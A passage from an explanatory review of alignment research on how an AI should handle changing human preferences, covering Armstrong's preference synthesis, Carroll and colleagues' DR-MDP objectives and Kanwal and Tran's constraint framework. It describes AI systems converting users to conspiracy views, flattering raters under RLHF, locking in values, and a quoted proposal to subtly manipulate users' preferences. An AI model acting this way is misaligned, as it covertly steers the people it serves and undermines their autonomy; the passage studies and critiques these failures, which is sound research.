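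Suppose Alice's preference for scrolling in the evening has weight 5 and her preference for reading has weight 4. She also has a meta-preference, with weight 2, for wanting to read more than she wants to scroll. The simplest rule is to subtract 2 from scrolling and add 2 to reading, which leaves scrolling at 3 and reading at 6. If the meta-preference had weight 0.4, scrolling would stay ahead, at 4.6 to 4.4. Reading overtakes scrolling at any weight above 0.5.

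This simple rule is an illustration. The formula in the earlier post gives slightly different numbers because a statement affects only the statements that come after it. Alice's meta-preference comes before scrolling in half of all possible orders, so averaging halves its effect. At weight 2, it leaves scrolling at 4 and reading at 5, so reading still ranks higher, but the tipping point rises from 0.5 to 1. A meta-preference of weight 0.8 would therefore put reading first under the simple rule and scrolling first under the averaged one. Armstrong hopes such choices don't matter much, since his main requirement is that every version avoid disasters, which both presumably do. But the choice does matter to anyone who wants the AI to respect Alice's view of her own habits.

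The last step can also exaggerate small differences. If each activity's value is proportional to the hours she spends on it, an AI that maximises the total will give the whole evening to the activity with the higher weight, even if the weights are 4.6 and 4.4. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he pointed out that people tend to have diminishing returns, which makes their preferences easier to combine, and mentioned adding logarithms as one way to do so. Using logarithms of the hours, the AI would divide a three-hour evening into about 92 minutes of scrolling and 88 of reading.

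*Full toy model for preference learning*, from October 2019, applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has one set of preferences about cubes and a slightly weaker set about eggs. For example, its preference for having a cube in the right bin rather than the wrong one has weight 20, while the same preference for an egg has weight 17. It also has a meta-preference of weight 1 for treating cubes and eggs alike, which moves the two weights one point towards each other, to 19 and 18. A meta-preference of weight 1.5 would have made them equal.

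A further meta-preference, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It reduces the weight of every preference it covers by 2, which eliminates two preferences about the conveyor belt that had weights of 2 and 1. Together, those two preferences had produced penalties as large as 4.44 in the robot's utility function.

This makes the result depend on how the AI groups preferences. Suppose Alice has a meta-preference of weight 2 against her liking for fast food. If the AI treats that liking as one preference with weight 6, its weight falls to 4. If it counts burgers, fries and milkshakes as separate preferences with weight 2 each, all three fall to 0. Armstrong leaves the grouping to machine learning, and in the toy model he assumes it has been done well.

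### Preferences about the method itself

People can also have preferences about how the AI should carry out the synthesis. A philosopher might want her higher-order preferences to count for more than other people's do. The toy robot's answers vary depending on how a question is worded, and it wants the AI to trust those variable answers less. So the AI builds a second utility function that gives them less weight, and mixes it with the original. The mixture depends on how heavily the designers weight their own default procedure, which the robot's preferences don't determine.

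Armstrong also puts rationality in this category. In *Toy model #6* he describes it as just one way of resolving contradictions between lower-level preferences. When people can't find the flaw in an argument against their view, they don't always abandon the view, and he doesn't think we would want them to, especially if they aren't skilled at arguing.

Preferences about method are more restricted than the others. The AI always starts with the designers' standard procedure and applies it to the highest level first, even if the person objects to that procedure. A person's preference for giving simple values extra weight can count, but a preference for a simple final result cannot. Armstrong was worried about feedback, because "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a rule that rewards simplicity would strengthen the preference behind it.

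A critic might say that this only moves the disagreement elsewhere. According to *Partial solutions which likely do not work in the limit*, naive attempts to take meta-preferences into account replace a conflict between preferences with a conflict between stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences, and a person may have very many such combinations. The same discussion includes the milder view that many of these combinations are good, and that any process with a unique answer must favour some of them arbitrarily. Armstrong could accept this, since he says that he is constructing a utility function and that there is no true one to discover. But the objection weakens the hope that designers could avoid deciding which of Alice's possible futures is really hers, because they make part of that decision when they choose the starting procedure and its weight.

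### What happens to a wish to change

When Alice wishes she were more generous, the method increases the weight of her generous preferences. The AI then acts as though she had already become somewhat more generous. This suits a smoker who wants his craving to go away, because the AI will give the craving less weight. It does less for a student who signs up for an ethics course without knowing what she will end up believing, since she has no particular preference whose weight the method could raise or lower.

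The student wants to adopt a view if the arguments for it convince her. Armstrong accepts such conditional preferences only when their condition could be met by a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person. He gives them more weight if they fit a consistent picture of who the person is or wants to be. He restricts them because a preference such as "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it" would let in all the lengthy persuasion that his short questions keep out. But a good ethics course is also a long stream of arguments meant to convince, so the restriction would probably exclude the student's clearest preference about value change.

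The utility function also describes a person at one time or over a short period around it. Armstrong considers averaging over longer periods, since a short one gives too much weight to passing urges, but a longer one leaves more room for manipulation or drift. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes a further difficulty. Someone may want apples today and expect to want them tomorrow, but by then be bored of them and want oranges. If asked today which fruit she will want tomorrow, she would give the wrong answer. The toy model partly addresses this. If the robot has a meta-preference for following its future preferences, the AI can use its own, better prediction of them.

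The earlier post relied much more on such predictions. Armstrong considered a person who has never thought about liposuction. She would oppose it if the description she heard began "lazy people can cheat by…", and favour it if the description began "efficient people can optimise by…". So he had the AI average the weight she would give the issue across possible futures in which she considers it. Later opinions count for less, by a factor of 0.999 per day in his example, so an opinion from a little under two years later counts half as much. The average leaves out futures in which the AI has unduly influenced her, because otherwise the AI could choose her opinion for her.

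Armstrong said that this also captures predictable moral change, and his example resembles Alice's case. A man sees himself as disciplined and strongly wants to be slim. The AI foresees that he will find dieting unpleasant, give up, and come to accept his foibles, so it gives slimness a low weight now. An AI that treated Alice's resolution this way would discount it on the day she asked for help keeping it. Even if the forecast were accurate, she might still want the AI to uphold her resolution. The result depends on which futures count as ones where her values develop naturally, and Armstrong wrote that this vital definition still had to be worked out. Alice's own preferences about how her values change might help to define this, but the formula doesn't use them.

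### Why Armstrong expects values to settle

Armstrong recognizes that human preferences are not utility functions, but he wants to synthesize one from them because it would be stable. He told the Future of Life Institute that agents with inconsistent preferences lose value pointlessly, and that people will push their own preferences towards consistency as they get better at altering their minds. Since he expects values to settle anyway, he would rather start from a stable synthesis than let an unstable one drift to an outcome nobody chose.

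Armstrong also rejects the idea of refining a person's values until her preferences and meta-preferences agree perfectly, which philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. Very simple values reach it most easily, so aiming for it risks discarding much of what a person cares about. Synthesis therefore keeps people's faults. It filters out preferences that depend on factual mistakes, but Armstrong accepts that a selfish or bigoted person's utility function will be selfish or bigoted.

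This makes lock-in, where an AI keeps a person in values she might otherwise have revised, a serious possibility. In a comment on *A theory of human values*, the alignment writer Wei Dai objected that a scheme like this would fix people's values before they had learned how to settle philosophical questions. Armstrong himself saw a related problem, since many people regard moral growth as part of who they are. He also cited a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people hand over more and more of their thinking to automated systems until nothing of themselves is left, even though their preferences could all be satisfied throughout.

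People can grow in some ways while their values stay fixed, such as by gaining skills and knowledge. Someone who wants to be an anarchist if anarchism turns out to make people flourish can change her politics as she learns more without changing what she ultimately wants. People can also make bargains in which each side moves its values towards the other's. If an AI served everyone's preferences together, society might make moral progress without any individual changing.

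Change in a person's basic values is harder to fit in. Armstrong considers a sort of slider that would make people less selfish over time, but he thinks this feels like a cheat, because everyone would already know where it led. He also considers letting values change within defined areas. But changing values is always somewhat inefficient, so an AI that values efficiency will tend to eliminate the changes. Something would have to counter this tendency strongly enough to preserve actual changes, because an unused freedom to change would not be enough. He compares continued moral learning to a gratification, a process people like enough to accept a worse result for. He thinks designers would have to build it into the method deliberately, because the synthesis is unlikely to produce it on its own.

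Armstrong's account treats the desire to keep growing as a luxury that competes with a person's other goals, which is an odd result for anyone who hopes that an AI will respect preferences about value change. Someone who values her capacity to reconsider might instead regard her present goals as provisional. If that meta-preference were strong enough, a faithful synthesis of her preferences should reflect it, but the result would still be a fixed function that assigns some value to change.

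### Refusing the answer

Some preferences refer to themselves, or to each other in a circle. For example, "All simple meta-preferences should count for less" is a simple meta-preference, so it would reduce its own weight. In the earlier post's method for the easier cases, no statement may endorse itself, and the AI averages over every order of the statements, which gives an answer even when they endorse each other in a loop. Armstrong thinks logical paradoxes can probably be solved too, with tools for reasoning under logical uncertainty.

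Armstrong worries more about people's resentment of being told what they want. If an AI announces that it has computed Alice's true preferences, she may reject them whatever they are. Armstrong treats this as a weak preference, present in nearly everyone, for rejecting the result of any synthesis. In the earlier post, he suggested that an AI might ignore Alice's objection if she would object equally to every answer. If she would object more to some answers than to others, the AI could treat her resistance as one more thing to minimize. In the agenda, he compared her objection to a gratification, since she may object only to having the result imposed on her.

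The earlier post also describes how this resistance could lead an AI to manipulate the person. Suppose the AI expects that Alice is equally likely to end up not caring about something, a weight of 0, or caring about it intensely, a weight of 10, so it uses 5. Whichever way she changes, she will disagree with an AI that still acts on 5. If she prefers to agree with the AI's account of her, the AI can satisfy that preference by steering her towards 5.

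In the agenda, Armstrong proposed involving the person in constructing the function, so that she would accept it more readily. The AI might produce a first version and refine it with her. He added that, if the designers were confident that the function was pretty safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it".

A commenter asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong answered that people's preferences are inconsistent, so a person told what her true preferences are will probably insist that they are subtly different. The commenter suggested letting people object and changing the utility function if they think they want that. Over time they might learn that being capricious with their AI doesn't help them. But if they discovered that the AI was manipulating them, they might rebel more and trust it less.

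The commenter's objection is practical and would lose its force if the person never found out about the manipulation. But the method also has an internal problem, because many people strongly prefer not to have their values covertly influenced. If the synthesis recorded this preference properly, an AI that followed the resulting function would count the manipulation as a loss. If the synthesis missed it, the designers had no reason to be confident in the function. Armstrong does say that people's other preferences should stop an AI from forcibly rewriting them to want its version of their values, and it is hard to see why those preferences wouldn't also count against doing it subtly.

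### After 2019

Armstrong spent the months after publication turning the agenda into something he could calculate, revising it as he went. In *Toy model piece #1*, he explained that his definition of a partial preference couldn't express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is". He revised the definition again in *Toy model piece #4* because changing one thing while holding the rest constant makes sense only locally. For example, an idyllic village stops being one long before its population reaches a trillion. The finished toy model used an invented robot because he could find no existing machine-learning system that was transparent enough, and he hoped that a real one would replace it.

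In January 2020 Armstrong tried synthesis on himself by ranking the Star Wars films. He was sure of the best and the worst, but the order in between didn't exist until he worked it out, and he thought he would have produced a different one in a different mood. He took this as support for the idea that people construct such orderings. Several considerations had acted as his meta-preferences, including avoiding circular rankings, favouring criteria he could defend in public and wanting to show that one of the films wasn't so bad. He doubted that all of them really were meta-preferences, and conceded that if the category was unclear, that part of the agenda needed work. An AI may have similar trouble telling which of Alice's remarks about her diet are meta-preferences and which are ordinary preferences.

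By 2022 Armstrong was working at a company called Aligned AI on *concept extrapolation*, extending a concept sensibly when the circumstances that gave it meaning change. Suppose developers train an AI on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Once the AI can edit the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling person, so it has to consider whether its goal was about the smiles or the words. Armstrong told AXRP that he and his colleagues concentrated on getting the AI to generate good candidate interpretations, because most of the difficulty is in getting the right one on the list. He regarded asking a human to choose among them as a stopgap for current systems.

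This work expands the step of the 2019 agenda that extends a person's preferences to situations she has never considered, and it still uses meta-preferences. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the possibility that a person who wants a high bank balance today might want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps growing, reaches a certain length. Her past choices don't rule this out. Armstrong replied that most people would say no if you asked whether they would like their values to reverse for such a reason, and that an AI could count their answer as evidence against extending their preferences that way.

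That works for reversals unrelated to anything the person cares about. The contented Alice's change of heart is harder, because soothing someone's worries is a recognisable way of helping her, and she might or might not accept it. Armstrong also gave an example of a change he considered a success, the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He admitted that this outcome seems to contradict what the writers intended, but thought one could trace a fairly straight line between the two. However, he was judging the change after it had happened, while Alice's assistant has to decide beforehand.

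Armstrong was also unsure how to combine ordinary preferences with meta-preferences. An AI could extend a person's ordinary preferences first and then fit them to her meta-preferences, or it could extend the meta-preferences first and then bring the ordinary ones into line with them. He said that nobody knew which approach would work better and that some might fail immediately. He expected experiments to show which one to use.

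## Formal models of an AI whose actions change the preferences it serves

Armstrong's method produces one utility function for Alice and keeps it fixed. Carroll and colleagues model an AI whose actions can change a person's reward function, and they compare eight rules for deciding which version of the person the AI should serve.

### A reward function that can change

The model extends the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard tool for describing choices over time. An MDP has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, H.

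A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, replaces the single reward function with a family of them. Each has a label θ, and the person has one of them at any given time. The transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that the world moves from state s to s′, and the person from reward function θ to θ′, when the AI takes action a. A single action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges the result.

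Carroll and colleagues use θ for everything in a person's state of mind that affects her judgments, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They doubt that feeling full after breakfast should count as a change of reward function, but current methods for learning what people want cannot separate such passing states from preferences. By their working definition, a person's reward function changes whenever a learning method would get different scores from her, so hunger could be enough to change it.

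In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step. Doing nothing lets him keep his ordinary views, or restores them if he has lost them. Ordinary Bob scores each showing −100 and would want the system never to do it, even if he became a believer. Converted Bob scores each showing +100 and would want the system to continue even if he stopped believing.

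Never showing the theories is the best policy by ordinary Bob's scores, and always showing them is the best by converted Bob's. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best by all of them, the AI can follow it. In an ambiguous case like Bob's, somebody has to choose an objective, a formula that sets which reward function's scores count at each step.

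Carroll and colleagues argue that even if a single reward function took the person's state of mind as an input, designers would still have to decide whether Tuesday's conspiracy video gets the score Bob gives it on Tuesday, the one he would have given it on Monday, or the one he will give it on Wednesday. Carroll and colleagues also prove that designers can always rewrite a DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP once they have chosen an objective, but the proof doesn't show which objective to choose.

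### Real-time, final and initial reward

*Real-time reward* scores each step by the reward function the person has at that step:

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The idea behind this objective is that each moment should be judged by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wanted when they clicked.

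For Bob, the first showing scores −100 because ordinary Bob judges it, and each later showing scores 100 because converted Bob judges it. The total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2), or 800 over ten steps. If doing nothing scores 0, converting him scores higher at any horizon longer than two steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, the change is optimal under real-time reward over a long enough horizon, however much it lowers the score at first.

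Maximizing real-time reward can even override a preference that every version of a person shares. In another of their examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction by 5 points, but the changed version scores both options higher, so the AI keeps influencing her until the last step. Over ten steps it collects 185 points, against 50 for leaving her alone. Adding the scores assumes that a point from one version is worth the same as a point from the other, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

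*Final reward* uses the scores the person would give at the end, Σ R_θH(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), assuming that people judge best in retrospect. This makes Bob's case worse. Even with a horizon of one step, the AI does best to show him the theories, because he will then believe them and approve of having seen them. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's answers after reading them. Training on such ratings creates an incentive to win the rater's approval by any means available, including flattery and hiding information.

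*Initial reward* uses the scores the person would give at the start, Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Developers approximate it if they learn what someone wants once and then train an AI to maximise that. Changing the person's later views cannot change the scores, so it looks like a safeguard. If Bob starts with ordinary views, the AI leaves him alone.

If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, however, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, it converts him again because it still acts on his initial preferences. This is lock-in, which Armstrong's fixed utility function also risks. Relearning Bob's preferences from time to time may not help, since if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask to remain one.

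An AI can also lock in someone's preferences by denying her the experience that would change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whichever task she does, such as putting onions in pots or delivering finished soups. Suppose she begins by caring only about delivering soups. A robot that maximises her initial reward would block her from picking up an onion, even when the onion would raise her score in the game, because she might come to enjoy handling onions. A robot that maximises real-time reward would instead block the plates until she switched to onions, because each soup takes three onions and a player who likes handling them has more to enjoy.

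An AI that optimizes initial reward can also push people away from their starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. By his initial scores, the assistant should get him writing and keep him at it permanently, although he would then score each step at −10. Carroll and colleagues show that such examples can be made arbitrarily bad.

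The other two objectives lead the assistant to treat Derek differently. Under real-time reward it leaves him alone, which Carroll and colleagues consider acceptable. Under final reward it makes him a poet and then stops encouraging him at the last step, apparently because he then drifts back to being an ambitious non-poet who looks back on the poetry with approval.

Real-time reward gives a bad result for Bob but not for Derek. Initial reward gives a bad result for Derek but not for Bob, at least if Bob starts with ordinary views. Final reward gives a bad result for both.

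### Measuring influence against doing nothing

To limit an AI's influence, designers first have to define it. Carroll and colleagues compare a person's development with the *inaction baseline*, which is how she would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Under inaction, each sequence of reward functions she might go through has some probability, and any policy that changes these probabilities influences her. This includes side effects, so an AI that acts at random and happens to change her views has influenced her.

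Two of the objectives use the baseline. *Natural shifts reward* scores each step with the reward functions the person would probably have had at that point without the AI. This avoids lock-in, because the standard changes as the person would have changed. But it doesn't protect Derek, because he would have kept wanting to be a poet without the AI, and that ambition still favours pushing him. *Constrained real-time reward* lets the AI maximise reward as the person scores it at each moment, provided the probabilities of how their preferences develop stay exactly as they would have been without the AI. This protects both men, but mostly because it stops the AI from doing anything.

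Neither objective allows an AI to help someone develop in a better direction than she would have taken alone, which is the main thing people want from a tutor or a therapist. The baseline can also be hard to specify, because a news feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

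Shortening the horizon also discourages influence, because the AI never collects the later rewards. *Myopic reward*, the extreme case, counts only the next step, which removes the reason to convert ordinary Bob. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon discourages clickbait, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. However, a longer horizon might also let a system learn that making users addicted increases its reward.

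It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender picks videos one at a time, each time choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its operators keep retraining it on the results, under mild assumptions it ends up with the policy that long-horizon training would have found.

### Letting every version of the person decide

The last two objectives do not depend on when the person gives her scores. *Privileged reward* uses a single reward function that the designers consider correct, such as the one she would have after ideal reflection. This objective is sound if they choose well, but how to choose well is the original problem. It can also defeat itself, as in Derek's case, where satisfying the chosen preferences may require turning him into somebody who lacks them.

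*ParetoUD* is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

E[Σ R_θ | policy] ≥ E[Σ R_θ | inaction], for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to one reward function and at least as good according to the others.

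One illustration of ParetoUD is Taylor, who cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI can talk Taylor into either career or leave things as they are. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that remaining undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage either career, without requiring anyone to say which influence is legitimate.

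The drawback of ParetoUD is that any version of the person can veto a policy. Ordinary Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, and the Derek who hates writing vetoes the happy-poet policies, so only inaction passes in either case. Carroll and colleagues list the best policies for five examples, and under ParetoUD the best policy is inaction in four of them. In the fifth, Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for, so the AI makes him more anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks the amount he originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues mark that result as hard to assess.

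The veto also extends to versions of a person that only bad influence could produce. If the system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that possible Bob would have as much say as the current one. He could not force the system to convert him, but he could block a policy he objects to, even if it would help the current Bob.

The eight objectives compare as follows. The entries for Bob assume that he starts with ordinary views and that the horizon is long enough for conversion to be worthwhile.

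| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob | What it does to Derek | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, for that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | The AI gains by turning people into versions that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI gains by shaping the last opinion |
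| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | It locks in starting views and can leave the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The versions likely to arise without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | It allows harmful influence that those versions favour, and rules out improving on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI leaves her development unaltered | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | It often permits little except inaction |
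| Myopic reward | The present person, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | The AI is less capable and still uses influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Designers must decide which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Disagreement among versions may leave only inaction |

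All of this assumes that the AI already knows every reward function the person might come to have, and what would cause each one. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning these from many people, on the assumption that different people pass through the same states of mind. A system would then predict converted Bob's scores by asking existing conspiracy theorists. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing an objective remains difficult even when the AI has perfect information.

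### Scoring the change itself

Carroll and colleagues use another example to show what the model leaves out. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even at times when she will be tired and object. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the system to convert Bob, and an objective based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases the same way.

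Diana's and Bob's cases could differ in what each person thinks about the change. Diana may be happy for a trainer to turn her into someone who likes exercise, even while she dislikes the nudge. Bob may regard becoming a conspiracy theorist as a disaster in itself. The DR-MDP has no direct way to represent these attitudes, because its reward functions score what happens in the world and what the AI does, but not the move from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their model, a preference about influence appears only indirectly, when influence is the best policy under one of the person's reward functions. They suggest that letting people score such moves explicitly might capture legitimacy and autonomy better, but they do not develop the idea.

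A simple version is easy to add to Bob's case. The calculation that follows is an illustration and does not come from their paper. Suppose Bob's reward function also charges a penalty c whenever his reward function changes, and the AI maximises real-time reward. Converting him now earns

100(H − 2) − c

over H steps. If leaving him alone scores 0, the penalty deters the AI only when c is greater than 100(H − 2). For ten steps, that means more than 800. For a hundred steps it means more than 9,800. The exact threshold depends on the score for doing nothing. If leaving Bob alone earned 10 points per step, as leaving tired Diana alone does, the threshold for ten steps would be 700.

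Bob objects once, at the moment of conversion, while converted Bob's approval accumulates for as long as the system runs. If it runs long enough, that approval outweighs any finite penalty for converting him, however strongly he objects. This is consistent with the earlier theorem about long-run averages, since a one-off penalty affects the average less as the number of steps grows. A hard constraint that rules out policies that convert him holds at every horizon because the AI cannot trade it off against anything.

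One could make the penalty grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar defence of real-time reward, in which Bob, if he truly objects, should score his first conspiracy video more negatively the longer the system will run. They reply that this lets ordinary Bob set his score in response to converted Bob's. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores in return, and the two could keep responding to each other forever. The same would happen with the penalty. A hard constraint prevents this, but only because the designers have decided in advance that ordinary Bob's objection takes priority.

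The penalty also applies whichever way Bob's preferences change. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it applies to his recovery. Suppose c is 900, which was enough to protect ordinary Bob for ten steps, and the theories have begun to irritate him, so that each showing scores −50. Without the penalty, the AI would stop showing them. With it, continuing for ten steps loses 500 points and stopping loses at least 900, so the AI continues. The hard constraint against changing his reward function does worse. Bob would return to his ordinary views if the system did nothing, so the constraint would require it to keep feeding him conspiracy theories.

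A penalty for departing from the inaction baseline avoids this. Bob would recover if the system did nothing, so the system would be penalized for keeping him converted. But this works only for people who would recover by themselves. The penalty could instead apply only to becoming a conspiracy theorist. Ordinary Bob would presumably want that, while converted Bob might want a penalty for ceasing to be one. The designers would again have to choose between two versions of Bob, this time between their preferences about change.

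### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026) use hard constraints in *Constructive Alignment*, which they presented at a machine ethics workshop in January 2026. The paper builds on the DR-MDP but rejects ParetoUD as so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. They argue that influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that designers should therefore govern it.

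Kanwal and Tran make the model of the person more detailed. Her preference state θ has layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. She also has beliefs, b, which can change separately. They also distinguish what the AI does from how its designers set up the interaction, such as the way an app frames its options. The AI tries to maximise an estimate of her well-being over the trajectory τ, which is everything that happens from the first step to the last step, T. It may use only policies that satisfy five constraints, which they call meta-preferences.

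The first is *inner coherence*, which limits conflict between the layers. D_coh measures how much the layers disagree about what to do, and the AI must keep the total, with later conflict discounted by a factor γ, within a tolerance:

Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, xₜ, bₜ) ≤ ε_coh,

where x is the state of the world. Their example is someone who works more to support her family until the work undermines her family life. They want the AI to help her adjust the lower goal to fit the higher commitment. The formula, however, measures only disagreement, and giving up the commitment would reduce that just as well. An assistant could make Alice more coherent by talking her out of caring about her health.

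*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person approve in retrospect:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl is high if, looking back from her final preference state θ_T, she would have preferred some readily available alternative.

*Bounded influence* limits how far the AI moves her preferences away from where they would have been under a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time t is the distance between her expected preference states under the two policies,

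Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

and the constraint sets a budget for the sum of the gaps and a cap on each one:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

*Epistemic integrity* forbids the AI from making her factual errors worse. For every belief that affects her preferences, the expected error must not grow:

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ).

It covers facts but not moral disagreement. It would stop an assistant from telling Alice that fast food is harmless, but not from steering the conversation to something more cheerful whenever she brought up her health.

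The fifth, *empowerment under uncertainty*, has no formula of its own. The AI should favour policies that keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants or when her preferences are unstable. Other researchers measure empowerment by how strongly someone's actions affect which future states she can reach. Kanwal and Tran add that the AI should also preserve her ability to form and revise her views.

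The five meta-preferences are constraints that reflect Kanwal and Tran's judgment about what good influence looks like, not the preferences of the people the AI serves. The method has no step for checking whether Alice agrees with them. Kanwal and Tran take the term from Franklin and colleagues but change its meaning. They acknowledge that the set is "not uniquely correct" and reflects normative choices, and they see making such choices explicit as one of the main purposes of the framework.

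Some people would reject parts of the framework. A novelist may value her inner conflicts and not want an AI to reduce them. Someone who asks an AI to help her leave a strict religious community may want her preferences to change a lot, and quickly. A student who hopes an ethics course will surprise her has no reason to want a small influence budget, and might care much more about how the arguments reach her. The framework could allow for these differences by letting each person set her own tolerances and choose which constraints to drop. But then she would need views about quantities such as B and δ_max, and an AI that gained from a larger budget would have an incentive to talk her into one.

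Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because it relies on the person's judgment at the end, which the AI may have shaped. Bob approves of his conversion once he has been converted, and Alice approves of the soothing once she is contented. On this constraint alone, an AI that thoroughly changes a person's values will do better than one that changes them halfway and leaves the person with regrets.

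Kanwal and Tran's framework can answer this with bounded influence, which caps the gap between the changed person and the person she would have been under π₀, whether or not she approves of the change. If the cap is tight enough, the AI can never convert Bob, and the Bob who looks back at the end is close to the one he would have become anyway, so his endorsement is meaningful. The constraint also works better than the one-off penalty over long periods. Because the gap is summed over time, a lasting change adds to the total at every step, so the longer the AI works for someone, the smaller the lasting change it can make under a given cap.

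That last feature restricts a good tutor as much as a manipulative feed. The constraint measures how far preferences move, not how they move. The dieter would use up the same amount of budget whether her husband drugged her coffee or she cut down on sugar for a month, although the difference between those two routes was what she cared about. Epistemic integrity may catch the secret drugging if it leaves her with a false belief about why her appetite changed, but it would not catch an influence she knew about and resented.

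The formula compares expected preference states, which are averages, so it can miss influence that the DR-MDP definition would detect. Suppose an AI has an even chance of pushing a moderate voter to the far left or to the far right. On a simple left–right scale the two possibilities average out, so the AI appears to have had no influence. Carroll and colleagues' DR-MDP definition would register the change because it compares the probabilities of every path. The AI also still maximises estimated well-being within the limits, so it has a reason to use all the influence it is allowed, in whichever direction raises the estimate. The size of the budget therefore matters a great deal, and setting it sensibly requires experiments on how far AI systems actually shift people's preferences.

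The choice of baseline, π₀, matters as much as the influence budget. Kanwal and Tran leave it open and say it should suit the context, so it might be minimal intervention in one setting and, in education, what a human tutor would do. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful way, as with addiction or violence. Suppose Bob became a conspiracy theorist before he ever used the system and would remain one without it. Under a no-intervention baseline, helping him out of it uses up the influence budget, while leaving him there uses none of it. If the baseline were instead what a well-informed friend would do, the AI could help him, but the designers would have decided which way Bob's views ought to go when they chose that friend.

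## Whether preferences about value change are stable over time

An AI assistant most needs a user's guidance about value change once the user's values have started to shift. Suppose Alice tells her assistant in January that she is open to caring less about her diet, but only if she learns something new about her health. By June she has stopped caring about her diet for some other reason, and the assistant must either follow her January instruction or go against it.

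Three things could have changed by then. Alice's ordinary values might have changed, so that she likes fast food more and worries about her health less. Her preference about how those values change might have changed, so that she no longer minds if someone soothes her worries away. Or she might still mind, but less than before, which can be enough to change what the assistant does. In the earlier example, reading ranked above scrolling only while the weight of Alice's wish to read more stayed above a certain point.

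The proposal has a problem if people's preferences about value change, or the strength of those preferences, shift along with the values they are supposed to govern. A change in ordinary values alone doesn't count against it, since such preferences would be useless if values never changed. Yet nearly all the evidence concerns ordinary values. It shows roughly how much people's answers vary over days when little has happened to them, and there is little reason to expect steadier answers to less familiar questions about value change. It shows almost nothing about whether preferences about value change last for years, since someone could switch political party three times and want throughout to be swayed only by evidence.

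### The same choice, asked again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Participants saw eight features of each patient, including how many years of life the transplant would add, how long the patient had waited, how much they used to drink and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would not recognise them.

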